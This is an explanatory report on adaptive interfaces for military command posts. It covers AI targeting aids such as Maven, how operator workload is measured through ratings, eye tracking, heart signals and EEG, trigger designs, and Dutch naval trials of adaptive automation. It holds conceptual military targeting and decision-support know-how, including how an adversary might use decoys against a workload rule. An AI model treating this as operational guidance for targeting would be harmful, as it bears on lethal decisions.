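# Adaptive Interfaces for Military Commanders: Adjusting to Workload and Earning Calibrated Trust

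## Command posts, workload and trust: the basic ideas

An adaptive command interface is software for a military headquarters that estimates how busy, attentive or tired its operator is and adjusts accordingly. The operator is usually a commander or a member of the command staff. If the operator seems overloaded, the interface might hide part of a map, hold back a minor message or take over a routine task. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1970s, mostly for cockpits and drone control stations. Command posts now face a similar problem, because AI systems there can find possible targets and recommend actions faster than a small staff can examine them. An operator short of time then has to decide how far to trust each recommendation.

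### What a commander and staff do at their screens

A command post turns reports into orders. Staff follow the situation on a map, weigh options, seek or give approval and watch what happens next, while messages and alerts repeatedly interrupt them. What each person needs to see depends on their job. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of AI decision-support systems, gives examples: an air defender needs to see approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them, a logistics planner needs to see which units are about to run out of ammunition, and a theatre commander needs warning of unusual enemy behaviour.

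Interruptions are often difficult questions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples from their own experience. If a ship reports that half its launch cells have failed, which types of Tomahawk missile can it still fire? If planners swap one weapon for another, are the aircrew qualified to use the replacement? The answers are often in another unit's spreadsheet, and whoever looks for them has to stop other work and return to it later.

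The best-known US system for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds and US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven combines data from these sources, which can include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents, on one map.

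Maven's computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the detection and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the software ranks by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and follows its effects through the same sensors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews and a visit to an Army exercise, describes how Maven also sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets.

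The saving in labour is large. Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staffs had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

With collection largely automated, the workload shifts to judgement. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions evenly and none needed a second reviewer, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time for anything else. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers, who learn to double-check what they receive, find this harder as the volume of information grows and more tasks compete for their attention.

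### Workload, attention and situation awareness

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. It depends on the person as well as the task, so a plotting job that takes little of a veteran's capacity may take all of a newcomer's. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), the standard account, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on it.

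Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) point out in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that attention is selective, and that people often miss a change on a display when they are concentrating elsewhere or when something else flashes at the same moment. An officer who is reading a message can therefore miss a new enemy symbol that appears in plain view, or a change that an adaptive interface makes to help the officer.

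High workload reduces situation awareness by leaving people less time to observe. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) describes a naval air-defence task, simplified enough for undergraduates, in which people watched between 6 and 24 aircraft at a time, warned some and engaged others. Users mostly scanned the display in quiet periods, but time pressure and mental effort in busy periods left them very little time to observe. A commander under the same pressure could keep answering alerts competently while losing track of the wider battle.

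Too little work also harms performance. When automation does nearly everything, the operator only watches, so their understanding of events fades and they check less. If the automation then fails, they must rebuild that understanding just as their workload jumps. Badly timed automation can cause both underload and overload in one shift. The psychologist Earl Wiener called such automation "clumsy", and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of an airliner's flight computer, which crews have to reprogram in the last minutes of descent if the controller changes the runway. An adaptive interface should therefore aim for a moderate workload, which sometimes means giving work back to the operator.

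### Adaptive and adaptable interfaces

An adaptive interface changes itself in response to the operator's state or the situation, while an adaptable interface changes only when the operator tells it to. Decision-support systems like Maven are adaptable because users can build their own dashboards. Maven also fits its display to the user's role and clearance, but CSIS doesn't describe any feature that measures whether the user is overloaded.

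Adaptable interfaces are easier to predict because the operator orders each change, but this adds work when the operator is busiest. Adaptive interfaces remove that work, but their changes can surprise the operator. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, a US Air Force report on cockpit displays, hoped that such interfaces would supply the right information before the pilot asked for it, but saw that in the worst case they would remove information the pilot needed. This could be serious on a command map: if the software hides a unit's symbol to tidy the screen, an officer may conclude that the unit has moved.

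### Four stages that software can automate

Designers must decide which parts of a task to automate as well as how much, because help with gathering information differs from help with making decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The table applies the model to Maven and to THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. The automation levels for THAAD come from Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo.

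| Stage | What Maven automates | Automation in THAAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering | Brings sensor feeds and reports onto one map | High |
| Analysing | Finds and labels possible targets | High |
| Choosing | Proposes and ranks weapons; the user selects | High |
| Acting | Sends fire orders to artillery units once a person approves | Low |

The stage matters most when the software is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw a list of possible pairings with distances and other facts. Others saw recommendations, given as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. The aid was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain facts did, and they sped up decisions.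 When the aid was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain facts, which people had to weigh themselves. The drop was worse with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, presumably because its users had less reason to be wary.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information but should automate decisions only moderately. Leaving people room to decide is sensible, but the experiment gives little reassurance that moderate automation is safe, since even a ranked list of every option misled people. Maven's ranking of weapons is a recommendation of that kind. Its yellow boxes are a borderline case because they look like information but already contain a judgement about what each object is.

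### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it. Trustworthiness consists of the system's properties that would justify trust, such as its accuracy and the range of conditions in which it stays accurate. An officer can distrust a system and still rely on it because there is no time to check, so a record of accepted recommendations is weak evidence that officers trusted the system and even weaker evidence that it was trustworthy.

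In *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides people's reliance on a system that is too complex for them to understand completely. Few people at a Maven screen could work out why a vision model drew a box around one truck but not another. Users can over-rely on such a system by accepting wrong recommendations, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct ones.

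Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the case at hand. Probasco reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed their detection algorithm got worse as the weather changed. A soldier with calibrated trust would check its clear-weather detections quickly but examine the images carefully once clouds moved in. The soldier couldn't use the algorithm's average accuracy over a year to decide when to make that switch.

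### The adaptive loop

An adaptive interface works as a loop:

1. **Measurement.** Sensors or software record something about the operator or the work, such as pupil size, missed messages or the number of aircraft on the screen.
2. **Estimation.** The system infers the operator's state, meaning current workload, attention and fatigue as far as they affect performance.
3. **Trigger.** A rule decides whether that state, or an event in the battle, calls for a change.
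4. **Change.** The interface alters what it shows, when it interrupts or which tasks it does itself.
5. **Response.** The operator uses, ignores or fights the change, and the next measurement picks up the result.

The second step is the least certain because nobody can observe workload directly. *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management*, a simulator study with five US Army helicopter test pilots, treats both workload and situation awareness as quantities that must be inferred from pilots' ratings, task performance and bodily signals.

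*DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) describes a prototype that measured workload and adapted the interface to it in a job close to command work. Lockheed Martin built it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The job was that of the Navy's Tactical Strike Coordinator, who assigns Tomahawk missiles from several ships to targets and reassigns them as targets appear or missiles fail. The work is so demanding that a newcomer serves a full deployment beside the previous coordinator before doing it alone. The prototype used pupil size to detect high load and brain signals to judge whether verbal or spatial memory was more loaded. About five seconds after the estimate crossed a threshold, the interface began to hold non-critical alerts for a quieter moment and to send critical ones through the less loaded channel. Fifteen volunteers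 tried a simulation with and without this help, and their success at retargeting missiles was 642 percent better with it.

The change also has to be temporary. Dylan Schmorrow, who ran the DARPA programme, told Avionics magazine (2005) that a map would show less detail only when necessary, because the detail helps people understand the situation.

### From adaptive aiding to Augmented Cognition

The engineer William Rouse developed adaptive aiding from the 1970s onwards. In a 1988 definition that Bennett quotes, the computer helps only when human performance needs support, and otherwise the person works unaided and stays "in the loop". Early designs mostly reacted to events. A 1985 proposal from the Naval Weapons Center would have switched on an aircraft's defences at the start of certain attack manoeuvres. By 1999 the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which adapted its help for Army helicopter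 pilots to the mission, had passed simulator and flight tests. DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme, which began in 2001 according to the military communications association AFCEA, aimed instead to infer the operator's state from brain and body measurements. In March 2003, 11 research groups tested 20 such measures on the naval air-defence task. St. John and colleagues found that 11 of the measures tracked changes in task load, though most of the 20 worked for only some participants.

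In the next phase, four industrial teams used sensor readings from the operator to adapt the interface automatically, for a foot soldier, an armoured-vehicle driver, the Tomahawk coordinator and a drone operator. Morrison and colleagues report gains of between 72 and 642 percent on the teams' chosen measures and call the phase "an unqualified success". The gains are hard to interpret because the driving result came from five people and the main comparisons were between an interface with help and one without. In several cases Morrison and colleagues could not tell whether good timing or better software had produced the improvement. In an earlier small pilot study of low-level flying, Bennett had found no significant difference between a display that adapted and one that stayed in its improved form throughout. There was still a case for timing, because the foot soldier's aids would have reduced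 situation awareness if they had stayed on all the time. But fitting the sensors took about an hour, calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes for each run, and body movement interfered with the signals. The prototypes mostly reacted once the operator was already at or near overload, and an operator who did not understand why the display had changed might do worse than before. The Army's later experiments turned towards training, where, AFCEA reports, officials could record the sensor data and review it after the exercise.

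## Measuring the operator's workload and attention

An adaptive interface can estimate workload from operators' own reports, their performance, their physiological signals and the number of tasks they face. Each of these measures can be misleading in a command post, where people talk, move around, drink coffee and worry about events they can't change.

### Ratings

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the person rates its mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings, though some researchers use a plain average. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four air-operations analysts filled in the questionnaire after writing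 a report on an electronic target by hand. Their overall score of 4.2 obscured the high mental demand of the task, which they rated at 6.0 out of 7. The overall score was lower partly because they felt they had done well.

A questionnaire completed after a task comes too late to guide adaptation during it. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes instantaneous self-assessment, in which operators quickly rate their workload as they work, typically from one to five. The Army test pilots in *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management* gave live ratings on a modified Bedford scale, which measures how much spare capacity a pilot has. Such ratings can go out of date between prompts, and each prompt interrupts the operator. The busiest officers are the most likely to ignore the prompts, and some may not want to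 report that they are struggling if the system keeps records.

Researchers also use ratings to judge other measures, often treating them as the right answer that a sensor has to predict. Errors in the ratings would then make even a perfect sensor appear inaccurate. *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the test-retest reliability of single ratings at about 0.75, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

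### Task performance

Software can record reply times, missed messages, keystrokes and errors without extra equipment, and can detect a problem as soon as a reply is late or wrong. But accuracy is a poor guide to workload. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) had 72 people do four tasks at once: keep a target centred, watch gauges, manage fuel tanks and answer radio calls. As workload rose, participants got worse at tracking the target and managing fuel, but they answered radio calls more accurately and monitored gauges slightly better. Reply times were a better guide because they lengthened in both tasks where the researchers measured them.

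Researchers sometimes add a small second task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and treat slow responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) warns that the extra task can add to the workload. In a command post, software could avoid this by timing the acknowledgements that staff already have to send. A slow reply can still come from a commander who is bored, on the telephone or has stopped to think, rather than one who is overloaded.

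### Eyes, heart and voice

An eye tracker uses a camera to record gaze direction, blinks and pupil size. Gaze is the most direct evidence of attention. An interface can use it to detect within a fraction of a second whether an operator has looked at a new symbol on the map, and highlight the symbol if they have not. However, gaze doesn't show that the operator understood the symbol.

Pupils widen with mental effort, usually within about a second. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) rates pupil size the most sensitive eye measure and cites a meta-analysis of educational tasks in which hard conditions widened pupils by 0.72 standard deviations. But pupils also shrink in bright light, so an officer who turns from a dark map to a white document may appear to relax. An adaptive interface could cause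 the same error if it responds to overload by removing dark map layers. The brighter screen would narrow the officer's pupils, and the software could wrongly record a drop in workload.

A chest strap or wristband records heartbeats. Mental load usually raises heart rate and reduces heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Heart rate can change within seconds, but variability takes minutes to measure. Xu and colleagues cite a recommended window of five minutes, and one common variability measure had almost no reliability in their flight segments, which lasted 56 to 158 seconds. Heart rate may be the better choice for another reason. Alsanousi and Prabhu review a driving simulation with 892 people in which it separated levels of load better than variability did.

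Neither heart activity nor skin conductance is specific to workload. Walking to another desk, heat, caffeine and anger can all affect the heart. Skin conductance rises with sweating, so it responds to any kind of arousal. A commander with nothing to do but wait for news of casualties may have a racing heart. Software that mistook this for overload might withhold messages the commander has time to read.

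A microphone can pick up changes in pitch, loudness, pace and pauses that may accompany load. Voice suits command posts because many staff already wear headsets. It can provide a reading as soon as someone speaks, but not while they are silent. Other people's speech can contaminate the recording, and people also raise their voices over noise or when excited. Talking also disturbs other measures because it alters breathing and moves the face. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) combined a microphone with a chest strap in simulations and held each level of load for five minutes to give bodily signals time to respond, but a burst of urgent messages in a command post could be over in less time.

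Measuring every kind of workload takes a lot of equipment. To measure it in people supervising a simulated drone, *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used a chest strap, motion trackers, an eye tracker, two armbands, a noise meter and a microphone. Staff seem unlikely to wear all of this through a night shift.

### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Alsanousi and Prabhu find the best evidence for measuring workload with theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the brain, which grow stronger as a task demands more working memory. EEG picks up changes within milliseconds, but software often needs a second or more of signal to estimate workload.

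Talking, clenching the jaw and moving the head create electrical signals that can swamp those of the brain. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) reviews 83 EEG studies, including one in which people did computer tasks while exercising. In that study, the software told two levels of workload apart 71 percent of the time for people on a treadmill but only 57 percent of the time for people on exercise bikes. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Theta waves can also grow stronger with drowsiness, so an interface might mistake drowsiness for overload and take work away from an officer who is falling asleep.

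Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. A rise in oxygenated blood usually indicates more mental effort, but it appears several seconds late because blood flow takes time to change. Head movement, poor sensor placement and thick hair can spoil the signal. The response may also fall at very high workload, perhaps because people tire or give up, so an overloaded officer could be mistaken for one who is coping well.

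### Computing load from the tasks

Software can also estimate workload from the operator's tasks, without physiological measurements. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe multiple resource theory as the prevailing account of workload. In this theory, people have separate pools of capacity for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial patterns, and for perceiving, thinking and acting. Listening to a report while watching a map should therefore be easier than reading two reports at once. A model based on the theory assigns each task a demand on each pool, adds up the demands of all current tasks and flags overload when any total exceeds that pool's capacity.

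*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a simpler way to estimate the workload of submarine crews who have to check alerts about cyberattacks. A few rules would turn data the submarine already collects into a load level. Load would be rated high if the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts, was travelling at periscope depth, had a torpedo tube open or had made three manoeuvres in an hour. Most of these readings would change as soon as the situation did, and speech, lighting and coffee could not affect them. A command post could estimate load in the same way by counting open tasks, unread messages and active radio channels.

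Such rules take no account of the person, so they would give a rested veteran and an exhausted newcomer the same score. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested their rules, and they call the link between such data and poorer human review a hypothesis. Even so, counting tasks looks like the best starting point for a command post because it is cheap and gives immediate results. Body sensors should be added only if there is evidence that they improve on task counts alone.

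### From raw signal to estimate

A raw recording needs several processing steps before it yields an estimate, starting with cleaning. In *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, Zhou and Liao (2022) recorded EEG from construction workers as they looked for hazards in photographs. They filtered out frequencies outside 0.1 to 40 cycles per second, removed components from sources such as eye movements and heartbeats, and discarded any segment that exceeded 100 microvolts. They did this after the experiment, whereas a live interface would have to do it within seconds. Alsanousi and Prabhu warn that heavy cleaning can remove part of the workload signal along with the noise.

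The software then reduces the signal to features, which are numbers that might vary with workload. Xu and colleagues divided their recordings from 35 pilots in light aircraft into 30-second windows, starting every 10 seconds, and computed features such as average heart rate and the number of skin-conductance peaks per minute. One model did better with ten skin-conductance features than with all 28.

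The system next needs a baseline for each person, because a heart rate of 80 may be restful for one officer and a sign of strain in another. Xu and colleagues adjusted each pilot's readings using the whole recording, which is impossible during the flight. A live system has to use earlier data, which can be a poor guide. Sale and colleagues filmed people for two minutes at each load level before the main session. A model they trained on those recordings alone reached only 37 percent accuracy in the main session, where guessing among the three levels would give 33 percent.

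Finally, a classifier compares the features with labelled examples and estimates the probability that the operator is overloaded. This probability has to be calibrated to be meaningful, so the operator should be overloaded in about 70 percent of the windows given a probability of 70 percent. The system also has to keep track of missing data. In Xu and colleagues' flights, the heart signal was usable in 91 percent of windows overall but only 87 percent during take-off. If signals drop out when people are busy, software should treat workload during a gap as unknown rather than low.

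### Accuracy on new people, days and tasks

Published accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test their models. If they randomly split windows from one recording between the training and test data, the test data will contain near-copies of the training data. Pušica and colleagues found that 37 percent of the EEG studies they reviewed split their data at random. Stricter tests use data from people, days or tasks that were left out of training. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) left out tasks, using recordings of 83 people in a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games. The table compares results on familiar and new data.

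| Source | People and measure | Familiar data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale and colleagues | 72 people in a desktop simulation; webcam | 85% | New people: 43% (guessing: 33%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 35 pilots in real flight; heart, skin conductance and temperature | 0.79 | New pilots: 0.60; new flight segment, same pilot: 0.39 (guessing: about 0.5) |
| Pušica and colleagues | 48 people in a multitasking test; EEG | 99% | New people: 67% (three levels) |
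| Pušica and colleagues | Three memory tasks; EEG | 86–89% | New task: worse than guessing |
| Oppelt and colleagues | 83 people in four applications; eyes, face and body | Up to 0.87 | New task: failed in some applications (guessing: 0.5) |

Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Their software had to detect when a pilot found a manoeuvre harder than expected. The 0.39 score is unreliable because each pilot flew only four segments. Oppelt and colleagues' figure is the chance that the model ranks a random high-load moment above a random low-load one.

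Models often fail on new people because they have learned to recognise individuals. In the study with 99 percent accuracy, each person gave one workload rating for the task and one for rest. EEG patterns are distinctive enough to identify people, so the software could recognise the person and repeat the rating. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which used data from air traffic controllers and other people, also warns that models use personal traits as shortcuts.

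Models can also learn signals specific to a task rather than signals of workload. In Sale and colleagues' simulation, participants moved their mouths more at the harder levels, probably because they had more radio calls to answer. A model that relied on mouth movement would rate any talkative officer as overloaded. Pušica and colleagues describe an EEG model, trained on a memory test, whose workload estimates in a flight simulator were unrelated to how difficult the flying was.

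Models also do worse on new days, since sensors shift and people sleep better or worse. One EEG model in Pušica and colleagues' review reached 66 percent on new sessions with four levels of load, but it often confused medium with high. Another, in an air traffic simulation, reached 55 percent on new people and could not separate the top two levels. An adaptive interface most needs to make that distinction, between busy and too busy. *Beyond Hearing* (2025), which tested earphone sensors on a mix of tasks, not only workload, reported 70 percent on new sessions and 59 percent on new users.

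Calibrating models to each person helps. When Sale and colleagues' models were trained on two minutes of a person's data at each of three load levels, they reached 50 percent accuracy for that person. With eleven minutes at each level, accuracy rose to 73 percent and was still improving, although individual results ranged from 23 to 98 percent. A headquarters would have to collect examples of overload from each officer, most likely during exercises, and a real operation might then count as a new task for the models.

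None of these studies tested commanders. Pušica and colleagues found that workload estimates were less accurate in multitasking than in single tasks when researchers defined load by the amount of work. Models that predicted people's own ratings did better, with up to 94 percent accuracy on new people, but the low ratings in that dataset came mostly from people at rest. Command work combines many tasks with constant talking, so accuracy would probably be towards the lower end of these figures.

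### Why the measures disagree

Workload measures can each respond to load and still give different results about who is overloaded. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people operate a simulated ground robot while watching for threats, for changes or for both. They recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, eye movements and ratings. The individual measures were reliable and several changed with the task, but the analysis found no general workload factor linking them. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014) found several separate factors, each tied to a single type of sensor.

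Suppose that under heavy load, officer A's heart rate rises sharply while the theta waves in A's EEG barely change, and officer B shows the reverse. Both measures rise with load on average, so both pass the usual test for a workload measure. But only A would be classified as overloaded by heart rate, and only B by EEG.

Measures also respond to different demands. In Matthews and colleagues' experiment, an EEG index and how long people's eyes rested on one point both distinguished doing two tasks from doing one. Several other measures distinguished the two single tasks from each other but were worse at detecting when people were doing both. Measures also respond at different speeds, so a pupil may return to normal before heart rate variability changes. They depend on effort too, so someone who gives up shows less strain under the same demands.

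A single workload number therefore depends on which sensors go into it and how the designer weights them. Averaging the two signals would make both A and B appear moderately loaded when both are overloaded. It would also hide the kind of load, which should determine the help an interface gives. The DARPA prototype for Tomahawk coordinators, for example, needed separate estimates of verbal and spatial load.

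A single workload score could still be useful. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* argues that concepts like workload are closer to tools for prediction than to descriptions of something real. By that standard, a good score would predict, better than a count of open tasks, which alerts a particular officer is about to miss. Adding sensors may improve such a score only slightly. In *REVELIO*, all the signals together reached 0.87, compared with 0.83 for eye tracking alone. Alsanousi and Prabhu recommend pairing signals with different weaknesses, such as heart rate and pupil size, rather than adding sensors indiscriminately.

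### False alarms in an eight-hour watch

When overload is uncommon, even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose software checks an officer once a minute through an eight-hour watch, and the officer is overloaded in 48 of the 480 one-minute windows. A detector with a sensitivity of 85 percent would catch about 41 of those 48 windows. If its specificity is 90 percent, it would also raise false alarms in about 43 of the other 432, so about half of its alarms would be false.

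- True alarms: 0.85 × 48 ≈ 41
- False alarms: 0.10 × 432 ≈ 43
- Share of alarms that are right: 41 ÷ (41 + 43) ≈ 49 percent

The detector also misses about seven overloaded minutes. These assumptions are optimistic for an officer whose data the model has never seen. One of the stronger EEG results that Pušica and colleagues highlight is 76 percent accuracy at telling two load levels apart in new people. If sensitivity and specificity were both 76 percent, the same watch would produce about 36 true alarms and 104 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be right. At the original sensitivity, specificity would have to reach almost 98 percent for four in five alarms to be right.

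A strong coffee or a hot room can disturb the signal for an hour, so many errors are not random. Waiting for two alarms in a row would remove most false alarms if errors were random, but it is less effective when the same disturbance can cause both alarms.

People tend to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, or waste time checking them. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them and reported that 83 percent were false. False workload alarms could be worse, because the officer may never see them. If the interface acted on each one, it would simplify the map or hold back messages 43 times in a watch when the officer could have coped without the change. A detector that is wrong this often should control only changes that do little harm when made by mistake.

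### Objections to monitoring commanders

Officers may not feel free to refuse a sensor that a superior wants them to wear, which makes consent difficult. Body data also reveal more than workload, since a heart recording can show signs of illness and EEG can identify the person it came from. Conklin and colleagues' design monitors the submarine instead of the crew. It uses no electrodes, eye trackers or biometric data, and it estimates load for the whole control room, so they see no need for consent. This protects individuals, but it can't detect when one of them is exhausted. The crew would still have reason to ask how the software decides which alerts they see.

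Officers may fear for their careers as well. A log of overload could make a commander who fought a hard battle look worse than one who had a quiet week, and many of its entries would be wrong. Some officers might then take off the sensors or hide their difficulties. Deleting the recordings after each watch could ease this fear, but it would also prevent officers from reviewing them later, which is one of the more realistic uses today. Xu and colleagues consider post-flight debriefing the most plausible near-term application. Letting officers review their own data while barring it from personnel files would keep most of the benefit.

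An enemy who could read the workload estimates would know when a headquarters was least able to respond. Wireless sensors might also reveal its position. Conklin and colleagues' design adds no new emissions, and it excludes signals such as the rate of display changes because an attacker could influence them. But it still counts contacts, and an enemy could create more with decoys. If 16 contacts made the software hold back minor alerts, an enemy who knew the rule could send decoys and then attack the network.

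The design limits this danger by estimating exposure to cyberattack separately from the crew's workload. When outside connections are active, the software shows the crew more alerts, however busy they are. It also records every alert it handles alone and periodically requires a person to review some of them.

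## Deciding when the interface should change

Once the interface has estimated the operator's workload, its trigger determines whether the interface changes. The trigger can react so slowly that help arrives after the operator has missed something, or so readily that the map keeps changing while the operator is coping without help.

### Five kinds of trigger

In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009), de Greef and Arciszewski sort triggers into five kinds. The table applies their list to a command post.

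| Trigger | Example | What it detects | What it misses | How late it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical event | A hostile missile passes a set range and nobody has engaged it | Dangers the designer listed in advance | Unlisted dangers, and whether the operator has capacity to spare | At once, or early if the event is predictable |
| Operator performance | Replies to alerts become slower | An operator who is falling behind, whatever the reason | Strain that extra effort conceals | After performance has fallen |
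| Physiology | Pupils widen and heart rate rises | Strain that has not yet caused errors | Whether the strain is harming the work | Seconds to minutes after load rises |
| Model of the operator or task | Unidentified aircraft exceed a set number | Load that is present or about to arrive | Fatigue, skill and other personal differences | Can act before load rises |
| Combination | Many unidentified aircraft and slow replies | Overload that one indicator leaves in doubt | Cases in which the indicators disagree | As late as the slowest indicator it requires |

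Only a model can predict workload far in advance. In *Workload-Adaptive Human Interface to Aid Robust Decision Making in Human-System Interface* (2014), Miller, Peterson and colleagues set out to build one for the US Air Force. It would estimate the operator's workload from upcoming tasks and adjust the automation to keep that workload within a chosen range.

Researchers disagree about whether an interface should wait until performance falls before it changes. Zhou and Liao favour performance as the trigger because the help is meant to improve performance, and because an operator with less to do may pay less attention. They cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser in which target-recognition software switched on only when people were missing changes on a map. Their workload was lower than when they had no software or when it was always on.

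Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, argue that workload is a better trigger than performance when performance is hard to observe continuously, depends on many things or needs protection before it falls. Command work fits that description because nobody can score a decision to hold back a reserve battalion within the next minute, and software can time only the routine parts of the job, such as replies to alerts. But they add the condition that removing work must improve performance. People under moderate load often adjust to new demands without doing any worse, and some enjoy the challenge, so taking work from them would gain nothing.

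### The Dutch naval trigger

De Greef and Arciszewski designed their trigger for a warship's command centre, where officers identify nearby aircraft and vessels and decide which are dangerous. They doubted that bodily signals were enough on their own. The body responds after the load has risen, so the reading is already out of date, and strain can accompany good work because people meet rising demands by trying harder. They also ruled out artificial second tasks as impractical on a real watch.

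The first indirect measure of workload in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) is the time an officer takes to reply to the ship's computer. The computer and the officer keep separate assessments of every track, the record of one aircraft or vessel. The computer signals the officer only when new evidence conflicts with the officer's assessment, for example when a track the officer has labelled neutral begins to look hostile. The software learns each officer's average reply time and triggers help when a reply exceeds that average by more than one standard error.

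One Dutch warfare officer's average reply time was 32.9 seconds, and adding the standard error of 3 seconds put the threshold at 35.9 seconds. The reply times came from an earlier trial in which eight warfare officers used a workstation without adaptive help. In one scenario, this officer took longer than the threshold to reply to seven of 21 signals.

One reply in three seems too many to treat as a sign of overload. The high rate probably resulted from basing the threshold on the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average and shrinks as data accumulate. Single replies vary much more, so the standard deviation, which measures their spread, would have been a better basis. The signals also came in bursts, and during one gap of more than seven minutes the software had nothing to time. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that reply times could help but needed to be combined with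 other information.

They therefore added a model of the load itself. It has three factors: how much of the time the person is occupied, how often they switch between tasks, and how hard the information is to process. They estimate the first two from the total number of tracks, and the third from the number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks. The software could also use each track's course and speed to estimate how many tracks will enter an officer's sector in the next few minutes, so that help could begin before the load increased.

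The resulting trigger combines this model with two performance measures: the average reply time and the number of differences between the officer's assessments and the computer's. A growing number of differences suggests that the officer's picture of the situation is out of date, but it is weak evidence by itself because the officer may know something the sensors can't detect.

When the trigger indicates overload, the computer takes over the work that matters least to the officer's situation awareness. A separate safeguard handles critical events, such as an unidentified aircraft that crosses a set range. If the officer overlooks the aircraft, the computer takes over only that aircraft, because the officer may have plenty of capacity and be looking elsewhere.

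### What the naval trials found

The first trial tested the load model without any adaptation. Eighteen university students worked through simplified scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. Their workload ratings rose with each increase in tracks. Because the total number of tracks and the number of hostile tracks rose together, the trial can't show how much each contributed to workload.

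The second trial was more realistic. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience, defended a simulated ship in scenarios of about 20 minutes. They performed better when the system adapted, although their ratings of workload and trust did not change. The journal article *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency gain of 60 percent, and 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. The evaluation found no negative side effects, but eight participants are too few to rule out uncommon ones.

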